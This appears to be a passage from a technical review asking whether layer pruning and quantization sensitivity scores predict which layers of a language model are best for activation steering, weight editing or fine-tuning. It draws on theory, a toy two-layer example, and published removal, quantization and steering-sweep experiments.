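If g·e is +0.1 for one token and −0.1 for another, the average is zero, but half the average square is 0.005. In practice, the positive and negative values don't cancel exactly. *First-Order Error Matters* (2025) finds a first-order term in Llama3-8B that is large enough to matter, because methods that adjust the remaining weights after each rounding step move them away from their trained values.

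The same cancellation also occurs when layers are removed and damage is measured on general text. In a fully trained model, no small change to the weights alters the average loss to first order, and this includes shrinking the output matrix of a feed-forward network by 1%. The average of g·f must therefore be close to zero for the feed-forward part of every layer, however important the layer is. Most of the measured damage from removing that part comes from curvature and higher terms. For steering, g·v need not average to zero, because training did not minimise the loss for the target behaviour.

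Fine-tuning moves a layer's weights against their own gradient, G. One step of plain gradient descent with step size η gives

fine-tuning: ΔL ≈ −η|G|²

*GRASS* (2026), a method for choosing which layers to fine-tune, uses a similar first-order argument to rank layers by their average gradient size, adjusted for the number of weights. The layer's current output does not appear in the formula.

These approximations are better at explaining how rankings can differ than at predicting any particular ranking. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared g·u with the true effect of activation patching on attention heads and neurons, in models of up to 9 billion parameters. Across 14 model-task pairs, the average error on the five most important components was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. Kendall's tau between estimated and true rankings ran from 0.35 to 0.72,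 so the formula ordered about 68% to 86% of component pairs correctly. Most of the error came from nonlinear responses in later layers. Removing a whole layer is a larger change than patching one head, so the error may be larger for layer removal.

Some of those responses damp small changes. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that small perturbations to the stream at layer 2 produced little response near the output, though how little depended on their direction. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found that the layers pull the stream back towards certain regions and that steering moves it from one region to another. Inside such a region g is small, so the formula predicts little effect at any strength, but a push strong enough to move the stream out of the region can have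 a large effect.

### A two-layer example

Removal damage and intervention success can rank layers in opposite orders even in a linear network. In this example, the residual stream has two coordinates and starts at (1, 0). Layer 1 adds nothing. Layer 2 adds half of the first coordinate to the second, giving (1, 0.5), and the output is the second coordinate, 0.5. The table shows how much each operation changes the output.

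| Operation | At layer 1 | At layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the layer | 0 | −0.5 |
| Add (1, 0) after the layer | +0.5 | 0 |
| Add (−0.6, 0.8) after the layer | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Add the best vector of length 1 | +1.12 | +1.00 |
| Take one fine-tuning step of size η | +1.25η | +1.00η |

Layer 1 looks safe to prune, but adding (1, 0) works only there, because layer 2 reads the first coordinate and nothing after it does. Editing layer 1 to write (1, 0) raises the output by the same 0.5. A layer that looks safe to prune can therefore be a good place to steer or edit.

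The size of the reversal depends on the vector's direction. The gradient of the output is (0.5, 1) after layer 1 and (0, 1) after layer 2, so the largest effects a vector of length 1 can have are √1.25 ≈ 1.12 and 1.00. The two layers are therefore nearly equal if the vector can be chosen freely at each. For (−0.6, 0.8), the layer that ranks higher on removal damage also gives the larger effect.

Real models show some of this evening-out. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning to train a separate steering vector at each layer of two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to improve their mathematics. Vectors at many layers gave similar accuracy. But by the time the shift from an early vector reached a later layer, it was nearly perpendicular to the vector trained there, so the vectors were not copies of one another. A layer that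 does badly with vectors made by one method might do well with vectors made by another, so the results of a layer sweep depend on the method as well as the layer.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that the match between editing and steering holds more generally. To first order, small changes to a feed-forward network's weights have the same effect as a shift in the stream after it. But the shift from an edit depends on the input. Changing the output matrix by ΔW shifts the stream by ΔW·m, where m holds the activity of the layer's neurons at that token. An edit can change one fact without changing others only if m differs between them, and removal damage does not measure that difference.

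The match also weakens as the change grows. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) convert LoRA updates into steering vectors. They bound the error by a curvature term times the square of the strength, so doubling the strength can quadruple the bound. Their vector at one layer includes the effects of weight changes in all earlier layers, so the best layer to steer could be later than the best layer to train.

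### What a low score implies

Suppose layers 10 to 14 each add almost nothing to the residual stream, so the stream leaving layer 14 is almost the same as the one that entered layer 10. If a researcher adds a fixed vector v before layer 10, and none of the five layers changes its output in response, the stream leaving layer 14 still contains v unchanged. Adding v anywhere in this range of layers should therefore have nearly the same effect.

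The condition about responses is essential, but compression scores do not show whether it holds. Let J_k be the matrix of slopes of layer k, which gives the change in f_k for a small change in the layer's input. A vector v added before the layer comes out as v + J_k v, so adding it before the layer instead of after changes the effect by α times g·(J_k v). Pruning scores depend on f_k, which can be zero when J_k is not. For example, a layer that copies a coordinate that is zero in the calibration text has f_k = 0 on that text, but it will copy whatever a steering vector puts there. Block Influence also ignores changes in length, so a low score does not guarantee that f_k is small.

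A more suitable score would measure J_k directly. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) does this by comparing the size of J_k with the size of I + J_k, where the identity matrix I represents the stream passing through unchanged. Computing this ratio doesn't require examples of the target behaviour. However, the ratio averages over directions, so a layer with a low ratio could still react strongly to one particular v.

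Two steering studies are consistent with the prediction but don't test it, because neither compared runs of idle layers with runs of busy ones. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) reports that a vector computed at layer 13 also worked at other layers, and that nearby layers produced more similar vectors. Sinii and colleagues found that the shift from a trained vector still pointed in nearly the same direction for all tokens one layer later, with a cosine similarity to the average shift of at least 0.8. The direction varied more between tokens in later layers. They also found that in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, vectors at layers 23 and 24 did worse than those at neighbouring layers because of how layer 25 normalises its input. This exception shows why later layers' responses matter.

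If the prediction holds, an engineer could use a compression score to group layers for a sweep, then test one layer from each run of idle layers and skip the rest. The score would still not predict whether steering there would work well or badly.

### Redundancy and self-repair

Removal damage can also be low because another part of the model does the same job. Suppose two layers each add 1 to the same coordinate, and a later layer treats any value of 1 or more as "yes". Removing either layer doesn't change the answer, but removing both changes it to "no". Steering that subtracts 1 from the coordinate doesn't change the answer either, while subtracting more than 1 does. Single-layer removal and weak steering agree in this case, but neither shows how much the answer depends on the two layers together.

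McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the finding to individual attention heads across ordinary pretraining text. Compensation was partial and noisy, but it reduced the effect of removing parts that were critical by other measures. Removal damage can therefore understate the importance of those parts.

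Removal damage can greatly understate a component's importance when other components compensate for its loss. In a well-studied case in GPT-2 small, three attention heads help the model complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times the total damage of removing them separately.

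Gong and colleagues also prove that ordinary scores cannot detect some backups. They construct a backup and a useless part with the same activation, gradient and single-removal effect in the intact model. Any score built from these three quantities is the same for both parts, and only removing the main part reveals the difference. On the GPT-2 heads, the best intact-model score ranked a backup above a non-backup 67% of the time, compared with 94% for a score that measures how much each head's effect grows once the main heads are removed. If whole layers back each other up in this way, an engineer who scores each layer once, on the intact model, would be unable to tell such backups from useless layers.

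Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backup components are inactive until needed. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they identified one or two neurons that carry just over half of the model's verdict on whether a statement is true. They then varied this signal continuously from its normal value (a dose of 1), through no signal (0), to the value for the opposite verdict (−1). Of 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 responded in proportion to the dose, and 52 of these were already opposing the signal at its normal value. When the signal is removed, their opposition stops too, which looks like backups repairing the damage.

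On this account, if the response is linear, weakening a neuron's signal and steering along that neuron's direction are different doses of the same intervention, so the effect of one predicts the effect of the other. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the effects of held-out doses between them with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91. But this test covered only single neurons on one task, and the response levels off beyond a dose of −1, where strong steering operates. The result is not evidence that removing a whole layer predicts the effect of steering with a vector in another direction.

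*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) tested whether gradients and removal damage rank a model's parts similarly when both are measured on the same task. This is close to testing whether the fine-tuning and removal formulas agree. Ye trained tiny models from scratch to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Each model had four layers and a total of 20 parts (16 attention heads and four feed-forward networks). The rank correlation between gradient size and removal damage averaged 0.72 for reversal but 0.27 for sorting, where it ranged from −0.18 to 0.64 over ten training runs. Parts with large gradients but little removal damage ("Gradient Bloats") clustered in the second layer, while parts with small gradients but high removal damage ("Hidden Heroes") clustered in the last.

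Redundancy explains much of the mismatch in sorting. Removing one Bloat lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while removing a model's Bloats together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict, but that ratio compares the joint drop with the average drop from one Bloat, not with the sum of the separate drops. The runs had 3.5 Bloat attention heads on average, so if Ye removed all of them together, the separate drops would add up to about 11 points and the joint drop would be about four times that. The effect is still large, although low individual damage is partly built into the definition of a Bloat. Joint drops ranged from 10 to 73 points between runs, and Ye left open whether pretrained language models behave the same way.

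The nearest evidence from a pretrained model is weak. Wietrzykowski (2026), in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, replaced each layer of SmolLM2-135M with the average of its two neighbours and found nine layers that seemed redundant. Zeroing all nine raised perplexity from 23 to over 15 million. But zeroing a layer is different from replacing it with an average, and the nine include the first and last layers, which have only one neighbour each and are reported with exactly 0.0% damage. Adding noise to the last layer alone raised perplexity to 1,289, so the collapse may have little to do with redundancy.

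### When the rankings should agree

Removal damage should rank layers as steering does under four conditions:

- The steering vector points along what the layer already writes. With v = f_l and α = −1, steering is removal.
- The target behaviour and general text depend on the stream in the same way, up to a scale factor that is the same at every layer.
- The later layers respond in proportion to the change.
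- No other part of the model compensates.

Steering towards something the model rarely does will usually violate the first condition, and a specialised behaviour may violate the second. A pruning score computed on general text cannot avoid the mismatch between losses, but scores that use examples of the behaviour, like Billa's, do avoid it.

The best theoretical case for transfer runs from quantization sensitivity to fine-tuning. Take a weight matrix that reads x at each token, and let g now be the gradient at its output. The matrix's own gradient is the average of g x′, where g x′ is the table of all products of an entry of g with an entry of x. The two quantities to compare are

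first-step gain from fine-tuning, divided by η: |average of g x′|²

sensitivity to random weight errors: average of |g x′|²

If quantization errors are independent and equally large, Xu's derivation implies that a layer's quantization sensitivity is proportional to the average of its squared gradients, with a constant that depends on the size of the errors. The gain from the first fine-tuning step depends on the square of the average gradient, which never exceeds the average of the squares. For the same loss and the same examples, quantization sensitivity therefore limits how much that step can gain. A layer with low sensitivity is a poor place to start, while a layer with high sensitivity may be good or bad, because the gradients from different tokens can cancel. This would justify using the score to rule out bad layers, but not to find the best one.

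The argument needs calibration data that contain the target behaviour, and with general text it gives no ceiling. It also covers only one step of plain gradient descent. The score has to separate a layer's sensitivity from the size of its rounding error. *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem* (2024) offers a way to do this by showing that, for small errors, the rise in perplexity is the sum of each layer's relative squared weight error multiplied by a constant for that layer. These constants are better candidates for transfer than the raw damage. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) notes that the result can fail at very low precision, where the errors are no longer small.

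A single score per layer also can't show that the layer is more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. If an error in one direction does 100 units of damage and an equal error in another does 1, the best single estimate is 10, which is ten times too low for the first and ten times too high for the second. *Beyond Scalar Sensitivity* (Yoshida and Ichikawa, 2026) proves a general version of this and calculates worst-case factors from 10 to 10 trillion for typical weight matrices. Rounding errors spread over many directions, so the estimate for them will rarely be close to the worst case. A steering vector has only one direction, so its estimate is much more likely to be that far off.

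A large effect is also different from a good result. Suppose a researcher raises the steering strength until it costs a fixed amount of general ability, as Raj does. The behavioural gain grows with α. If the first-order effects on general text cancel, the cost grows with α². The largest gain available at the fixed cost is then proportional to

(average of g_B·v) / (root mean square of g_T·v)

where g_B is the gradient of the behavioural gain and g_T the gradient of the loss on general text. If one layer is twice as sensitive as another on both measures, the researcher can steer there at half the strength and get the same gain at the same cost. So if both sensitivities follow the same profile across layers, a compression score predicts how strongly to steer but not where. A score computed on general text can inform only the denominator. If the numerator varied little between layers, the best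 places to steer would be those with low scores.

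## Removal experiments: which layers are redundant, and for which tasks

A layer's compression score depends on the loss used to compute it. Layer-removal experiments can show how much the ranking of layers shifts when the loss changes, which theory cannot predict. Almost none of the experiments in this section deliberately changes a model's behaviour, so they test only whether a layer's rank stays roughly the same across tasks, which it must if compression scores are to guide steering, editing and safety fine-tuning.

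In 2024, several research groups, including Men and colleagues, reported that a language model could lose many of its later layers and still answer questions almost as well. Later work has qualified this finding, mostly by using different tests.

### Choosing an answer or writing one

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored each resulting model on MMLU in three ways. Two of the methods use likelihood, scoring the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers. The third lets the model write until it reaches an answer. With likelihood scoring, only the first few layers seemed to matter. When the models had to write, removing middle and later layers also caused substantial drops. The models and questions were the same, so the difference in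 which layers looked redundant came from the scoring method.

This could happen even if the later layers play no special role in writing, because a long answer gives small errors more chances to do harm. Suppose removing a layer makes one token in 200 wrong enough to ruin the answer. About 99.5% of one-token answers would escape such an error, but only 37% of 200-token answers would. Generation may therefore expose damage that likelihood scoring is too coarse to detect. Either way, a removal score based on multiple-choice likelihoods is a poor match for steering, which researchers usually judge by what the model writes.

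The parts a model needs can change within one answer. In *DART-ing Through the Drift*, Tyagi, Cen and colleagues (2026) kept only the feed-forward neurons that were most active on the prompt, and the generated text became incoherent when it moved to a new topic. Updating the selection during generation produced summaries with up to three times as much overlap with a reference summary as the fixed selection did. The study removed neurons within layers, and the importance of whole layers may be more stable.

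### Early, middle and late layers

Researchers often describe a language model's layers as working in stages. Early layers assemble word fragments into words and phrases, middle layers combine these into facts and relations, and the last layers use the result to predict the next token.

The results from Song and colleagues partly fit this pattern. On HellaSwag, where the model picks a sensible continuation of a short text, removing an early layer lowered LLaMA-3.1-8B's score by up to 30 points, while removing a middle or late one made almost no difference. On a test where the model looks up the value for a given key, removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 80 points, and accuracy was otherwise nearly perfect. On GSM8K, where the model writes out its solutions, Qwen3-8B was also sensitive to the removal of much later layers. The largest drops exceeded 50 points, and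 layers 6, 23 and 35 were among those whose removal did the most damage.

These comparisons are harder to interpret than the one on MMLU because the task and the scoring changed together. The first two tests used likelihood, while GSM8K used generation. Results on MathQA, a mathematics test that Song and colleagues scored by likelihood, suggest that the task matters too. Damage on that test extended into the middle layers but never exceeded about 8 points.

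Whether reasoning depends on late layers also varies by model. LLaMA-3.1-8B was most sensitive to the removal of early and middle layers when it solved GSM8K problems step by step. In Qwen3-8B, layer 35 is the last layer, so it may matter for everything the model writes, not just reasoning. The layers that matter for retrieval differ between models too. The older LLaMA-1 7B also lost retrieval accuracy when layer 8 or 10 was removed.

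Later layers can even reduce accuracy. In *TELL-TALE*, Naim, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that for many tasks, predictions taken from intermediate layers were more accurate than the final ones. They also trained a small transformer on a single task and found that several of its layers were still redundant. This suggests that models don't have spare layers only because each task uses some of their many skills.

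A small experiment with BERT-base, an older model that reads text in both directions, linked these stages to quantization. It used probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from the residual stream. Parts of speech and phrase boundaries were easiest to read at layer 4, and names of people and places at layer 5. Quantizing a single layer damaged each property most when that layer was at or just before the one where the property was easiest to read, so the interpretability and compression measures roughly agreed in this case.

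Part of that agreement was inevitable, because the experiment measured damage at the layer where the probe worked best, and quantizing a later layer cannot affect an earlier one. The agreement is still informative because the damage came mainly from quantizing layers close to the best one, not evenly from all the layers before it. The same order, grammar before names, appeared in Qwen2.5-3B. The match may not extend to tasks that draw on general knowledge, which no single probe can represent.

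### Removing layers to raise accuracy

If layers differ in usefulness between tasks, removing layers that are unhelpful for a task might improve accuracy on it. The search in *TELL-TALE* tries removing each layer in turn, keeps the removal that gives the highest accuracy on a set of 500 to 1,500 questions, and repeats until accuracy falls too far. Naim and colleagues ran it on five models and nine tests. The table shows which layers it removed for three of the tests, with layers numbered from 1.

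| Model | ARC-Easy (school science) | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | 19, 20, 21, 29, 32 | 21 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (28 layers) | 19, 22, 28 | 22, 23, 26, 27, 28 | 19 |

The selections hardly changed once the search used at least 500 questions, so they are not just small-sample noise. For the two knowledge tests, the search mostly removed late layers. For mathematics, it removed an early layer from Llama, but the layer it removed from Qwen was also one of the three it removed for science.

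The gains varied widely. Removing Llama's third layer raised its accuracy on a harder subset of GSM8K from 39% to 59%, while removing five layers raised its ARC-Easy accuracy only from 89.0% to 90.4%. Compression scores could not replace the search. When Naim and colleagues chose layers by cosine similarity, removing two cut Llama's ARC-Easy accuracy from 79.5% to 58.5% (under a different scoring method), and choosing by perplexity caused similar drops.

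Some of the largest gains probably come from correcting the format of the answers. Removing eight layers from Lucie 7B, a French–English model, raised its MMLU score from 13% to 54%. Random guessing on four-option questions scores 25%, so the intact model was evidently not answering in the required format. Llama's 20-point gain in mathematics disappeared when the prompt included worked examples. The intact model then scored 60.7%, and no removal improved on that. The test also allowed only 200 tokens per solution, so a change that made solutions shorter could have raised the score. Removing a layer may therefore have changed how Llama presented its answers more than how well it reasoned. That change in behaviour would still be relevant to steering, but it would not show that layer 3 is bad for mathematics.

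In *TELL-TALE*, Naim and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama with LoRA before and after removing the layers that their search had selected. On MMLU, accuracy after fine-tuning was 63.6% with all layers and 63.5% with one removed. On CommonsenseQA, it was 81.9% with all layers and 81.8% with three removed. On Winogrande, a test of resolving pronouns, it was 85.0% with all layers and 87.1% with four removed. So the model did not need those layers to learn these tasks. But the results do not show whether training those layers in the intact model would have been less useful than training others, which an engineer needs to know when deciding which layers to train with LoRA.

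### When removal stops helping

In *TAPIOCA*, a follow-up, Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026) argue that removing layers helps only on inputs unlike those the model was trained for. To control the training data completely, they trained a 12-layer transformer to infer a straight line, f(x) = ax + b, from example points, with a and b drawn from between −1 and 1. On new lines from that range, no removal helped. On lines with a and b between −2 and 2, the search found layers whose removal cut the mean squared error from 0.0405 to 0.0344. But removing those same layers raised the error on the original range from 0.000008 to 0.0118.

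Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern after fine-tuning on mathematics. No layer removal improved its score of 87.5% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, but removing five layers raised its score on MMLU's high-school mathematics questions from 36.7% to 44.1%. Both tests cover mathematics, so they may differ mainly in format, with worked solutions in MATH500 and multiple choice in MMLU. Removing layers from a fine-tuned GPT-OSS model with 120 billion parameters also gave no gain on the mathematics it was tuned for, but raised its score on the MMLU questions by seven points.

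Sharma and colleagues attribute the harm to layers that stretch unfamiliar inputs. They approximated Llama's layer 3 by a linear map on MMLU questions about mathematics and religion. The map lengthened the residual-stream vector by a median factor of 1.2 on mathematics and 8.5 on religion, almost entirely along one direction. To test whether this distortion causes the errors, they inserted matrices that approximately undo each harmful layer's effect. This recovered 3.1 of the 7.4 points gained by removing those layers, so the distortion the matrices could correct accounts for less than half of the improvement.

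The finding supports the theoretical concern that a layer's score on ordinary text may not predict how the layer responds to steering, since steering also moves the stream away from its usual values.

### Does redundancy belong to the model?

If redundancy were a property of the model itself, different ways of measuring it should select roughly the same layers. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* tests this on LLaMA3, LLaMA3.1 and Qwen3, each with about 8 billion parameters. It removes seven or nine layers, chosen to minimise either perplexity on web text or a loss based on how strongly the model prefers correct answers to commonsense questions. For each loss, it uses seven search algorithms to choose the layers.

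With perplexity as the loss, the algorithms mostly selected a continuous run of layers from the middle to the later part of the network, while with the commonsense loss they selected layers scattered across it. The paper shows this contrast in a diagram but gives no number for the overlap between the two selections. It does report how much the algorithms' selections overlap under the same loss, measured as the number of layers two sets share divided by the number in at least one of them. Under perplexity, this overlap averaged 0.63 for the LLaMA models, compared with 0.12 to 0.16 for random sets. It averaged only 0.36 for Qwen3, and some pairs of algorithms shared no layers, so the choice of algorithm also mattered, at least in that model.

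Qwen3 had a perplexity of 15.6 before pruning. After the simplest algorithm removed seven layers, its perplexity was 25.4 when the search minimised perplexity and 7,165 when the search used commonsense questions. Yet the two pruned models answered 58.9% and 55.4% of commonsense questions correctly. A model with a perplexity of 7,165 could hardly write a sentence, but likelihood scoring doesn't detect this because the model doesn't have to generate text. An engineer who relied on the commonsense score would therefore consider some layers expendable that the model needs to write fluently, which matters for steering because steering has to preserve fluency.

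The effect on accuracy was less dramatic. Changing the loss shifted average accuracy by at most 5.8 points, while changing the search algorithm shifted it by up to 7.5. Quite different sets of layers can therefore be about equally good to remove. Some of the disagreement between rankings may come from near-ties, where a small change in the data reverses the order of two layers with little effect on accuracy.

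The experiment also changed the loss and the text together, so we cannot tell which of them changed the selection of layers. It used one random seed and 64 calibration texts per setting. Still, it shows that a list of redundant layers is incomplete without the loss and data that produced it. The model itself may also affect the selection, since some layers might be among the least useful under almost any loss.

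### Quantization sensitivity across tasks

Quantization offers a more direct comparison, because an engineer can round a layer once and measure several losses. *Beyond Activation Alignment* rounded one layer at a time to three bits in LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and recorded the percentage change in perplexity, in the loss on GSM8K solutions and in the loss on harder school science questions (ARC-Challenge).

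The perplexity and mathematics rankings were essentially unrelated. Kendall's tau was −0.08 in LLaMA and 0.02 in Qwen, so the two rankings put about 46% and 51% of layer pairs in the same order. The perplexity and science rankings agreed moderately in Qwen (0.38) but not in LLaMA (−0.20).

The last layer was by far the most sensitive in both models on all three losses. Rounding it in LLaMA raised perplexity by 131% and the mathematics loss by 109%, while rounding any other layer changed the mathematics loss by at most 2.2%. Rounding slightly improved the mathematics loss for ten of LLaMA's 32 layers. The near-zero correlation therefore mostly reflects the order of many small effects, which the study measured on only 64 samples.

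Small, noisy effects can hide a real relationship. If R_x and R_y are the correlations of each ranking with itself when someone recomputes it on fresh data, then approximately

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R_x R_y)

If the perplexity ranking were the same every time but two measurements of the mathematics ranking correlated at only 0.25, a true correlation of 1 between the two rankings would appear as 0.5. If the mathematics ranking hardly repeated at all, noise alone could explain a correlation near zero. Recomputing the mathematics ranking on a second set of questions would show how well it repeats.

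LLaMA's eight most sensitive layers for mathematics included five consecutive layers, 10 to 14 (numbered from 0), which is some sign of a real pattern. A random choice of eight layers would contain a run that long less than 1% of the time, although it is easy to find some pattern after seeing the data. The paper describes perplexity sensitivity as concentrated at the ends of the network, but four of LLaMA's eight most sensitive layers for perplexity were between layers 16 and 21.

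This study and *TELL-TALE* conflict more sharply over the third layer from the bottom. In *TELL-TALE*, removing that layer from Llama 3.1 raised the model's mathematics score by 20 points. In this study, rounding that layer in LLaMA-3-8B raised the mathematics loss more than rounding any other layer except the last. The models are closely related but not the same, and *TELL-TALE* scored written answers while this study measured the loss on given solutions. Still, two reasonable measures gave opposite results about how important this layer position is for mathematics.

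In *You Had One Job*, LeVi, Lapid and colleagues (2025) looked for task differences by scoring each layer of Llama-3.1-8B on trivia, mathematics and programming prompts, without quantizing anything. Layers scored higher if their hidden states were more varied and fluctuated less. Scores for trivia and programming were highest near the two ends of the network, while scores for mathematics were similarly high from the middle to the later layers. When the model was then quantized with more bits for high-scoring layers, its trivia accuracy was 57.0%, compared with 57.9% for the unquantized model and 53.4% with AWQ, a standard quantization method.

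This is weaker support for task-specific rankings than it appears. LeVi and colleagues report accuracy only for trivia, so they do not show that the trivia ranking would have failed on mathematics. Their method also leaves the first and last two layers unquantized and gives about 60% of the others 8 or 16 bits, which would help accuracy under many rankings. A second version, meant as an upper bound, chose layers by measuring the damage from quantizing each one alone. On Phi-4-mini it scored 0.7%, compared with 42.3% for the version based on hidden states. Its results for Qwen3 and Mistral are identical to two decimal places on both measures, which suggests a copying error in the table.

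Perplexity is still a good guide to some choices. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026) compared different ways of rounding the inputs of every linear layer in a model. In 33 of 34 pairs of settings for the same model, the setting that raised perplexity more also lost more accuracy on questions answered from memory. Perplexity predicted the size of the loss less well. Under well-tuned settings, it rose by 6% to 16% while accuracy fell by 10% to 23%, and the models mostly lost rare facts.

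The two findings are compatible. Quantization settings differ largely in how much error they add throughout the model, so a setting that does more damage overall is likely to damage each ability more. Removing different layers may damage different abilities, which an overall measure like perplexity cannot show. Perplexity's usefulness for choosing a quantizer is therefore not evidence that it is useful for choosing a layer.

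### From capabilities to behaviours

Engineers usually compute a layer ranking on web text or exam questions, then want to use it for a behaviour such as flattery or refusal. If the ranking changes between predicting text and solving mathematics, or between choosing an answer and writing one, there is no reason to assume that it holds for a behaviour it wasn't computed on. It might still work, but engineers would have to test it on that behaviour to find out.

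A layer ranking may transfer between related tasks. Naim and colleagues found that removing layer 12 from Llama improved scores on both of their mathematics tests, and that the best layers to remove from Lucie depended on the task, not on whether the questions were in French or English. Across models, removing early or middle layers improved mathematics scores, while removing later layers did more to improve scores on tests of knowledge and common sense. Sharma and colleagues tested the Llama model they had pruned for high-school mathematics on high-school computer science, where it scored 68%, compared with 66% for the unpruned model.

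The quantization results give weaker evidence for task families. In LLaMA-3-8B, mathematics and science shared four of their eight most sensitive layers, which *Beyond Activation Alignment* interprets as a sign of a common reasoning network. Two random sets of eight layers would share at least four about 8% of the time. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two subjects' layer sensitivity rankings were nearly unrelated, with a tau of 0.08.

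It is also unclear which family of tasks a behaviour belongs to. Flattery might resemble a knowledge task, because the model has to set aside an answer it could give correctly, or a writing task, because it shows in tone. An engineer can investigate this before steering by computing the removal score on two separate samples of prompts that elicit the behaviour, then comparing both layer rankings with the one from general text. If the two behaviour rankings agree with each other but not with the general one, the general ranking does not show which layers matter for that behaviour. If the two behaviour rankings disagree, the samples are too small to rank the layers.

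## Layer-by-layer steering experiments

In a steering sweep, researchers build a vector at every layer, add each one to the residual stream in a separate run, and measure how much the target behaviour changes and what else changes with it. Billa ran a simple sweep on Gemma-2-2B using five families of prompts, one of which is arithmetic, such as "2 + 5 =". To steer towards the answer "9", Billa averaged the residual stream at one layer over 74 prompts with that answer, subtracted the average over 546 prompts with other answers, and added the difference to the stream on those 546. The steering effect is the average rise in the probability of "9". Repeating this at all 26 layers gives the curve that a compression score would have to predict.

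The way a sweep is run can change the shape of that curve. Billa adds each difference vector without rescaling it, so a layer with a longer vector gets a stronger push. Across 27 concepts, vector length had a rank correlation of 0.96 with how much the model's predictions changed on unrelated prompts. If vectors also get longer from layer to layer, some of the variation in a sweep comes from the size of the push, not the layer's suitability. Billa also built and tested each vector on the same prompts, so the sweep does not show how well the vectors work on new ones.

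### Noise sensitivity and the logit lens

Billa compared the steering curve with two scores. The first is noise sensitivity, which measures how much a small random disturbance at a layer changes the model's output:

λ_l = average of |f(h_l + e) − f(h_l)| / |e|

Here f is the function the model computes from layer l to the logits, and e is a random vector whose norm is 1% of the residual stream's. The average is over ten such vectors.

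λ, one of the scores that researchers have compared with a steering sweep, is similar to quantization sensitivity because rounding a layer's weights also adds small, fairly random errors to the residual stream. However, λ measures the effect per unit of noise, so it does not reflect how large a layer's rounding errors would be.

The second is the share of prompts for which the stream at a layer already yields the right next word. It relies on the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The lens skips the remaining layers and applies the model's final step (normalisation and the output matrix) directly to the stream at an earlier layer. After "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," it might show an irrelevant word at layer 10 and "Thursday" at layer 22.

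The table shows how each score correlated with the steering effect across the 26 layers. The last two columns give the gain from steering at one chosen layer, as a share of the gain at the best layer. "Lens choice" is the layer with the highest lens score, excluding the last layer.

| Family | Lens correlation | Noise correlation | Gain at lens choice | Gain at second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
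| Sequences | 0.81 | −0.83 | 100% | 100% |
| Word changes | 0.87 | −0.74 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Analogies | 0.87 | −0.92 | 100% | 100% |
| Arithmetic | 0.72 | −0.99 | 100% | 92% |
| Geography | 0.76 | −0.73 | 100% | 79% |

With all families pooled, the noise correlation was −0.71 and the lens correlation was 0.78, so steering tended to work worse at layers that were more sensitive to noise. In three of the five families, noise sensitivity ranked the layers slightly or much better than the lens did, even though it uses no information about the correct answers. If this held generally, an engineer could steer at the layers least sensitive to errors.

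Depth may confound the correlation between noise sensitivity and the steering effect. Controlling for depth lowered the pooled lens correlation to 0.51, but Billa reports no such control for noise sensitivity. The model normalises the residual stream before computing the logits, so an error of fixed size matters less in later layers, where the stream tends to have a larger norm. Even if noise equal to 1% of the stream's norm changed the logits equally at every layer, λ would halve each time the norm doubled. In the arithmetic family, λ fell from 1,038 at layer 18 to 415 at layer 24. If noise sensitivity had a correlation of −0.9 with depth, and the steering effect had a correlation of 0.8 with depth, depth alone would produce a correlation of −0.72 between them. These figures are illustrative, but not extreme for quantities that change steadily through a network.

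Depth and noise sensitivity predict different results at the last layer, so it offers a small test. In arithmetic, λ jumps to 1,469 at layer 25, the last layer. If only depth mattered, steering should work well there, but its effect was −2% of the best layer's. Noise sensitivity therefore contains some information that depth lacks, but that information isn't very useful because an engineer can avoid the last layer.

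The final column of the table calls for caution for the same reason. Always steering at the second-to-last layer, without using a score, recovered 94% of the best gain on average. The layer chosen with the lens did clearly better only in arithmetic and geography.

Billa also measured the correlation between noise and steering only in Gemma-2-2B, whereas the lens correlation also held in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, at 0.66 to 0.93. One family had only four prompts with the target answer, and another had only three. Every correct answer was a single token. Computing a lens score requires a correct next word, which flattery and compassion don't have.

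An engineer could compute noise sensitivity for any behaviour, because it doesn't require a correct answer, but the same rule might not work. In Gemma-2-2B, steering towards a word worked best at layers 22 to 24 of 26, much closer to the end of the network than the best layers for sycophancy in Raj's experiments. If λ also falls with depth in Raj's models, steering where it is lowest would be much too late.

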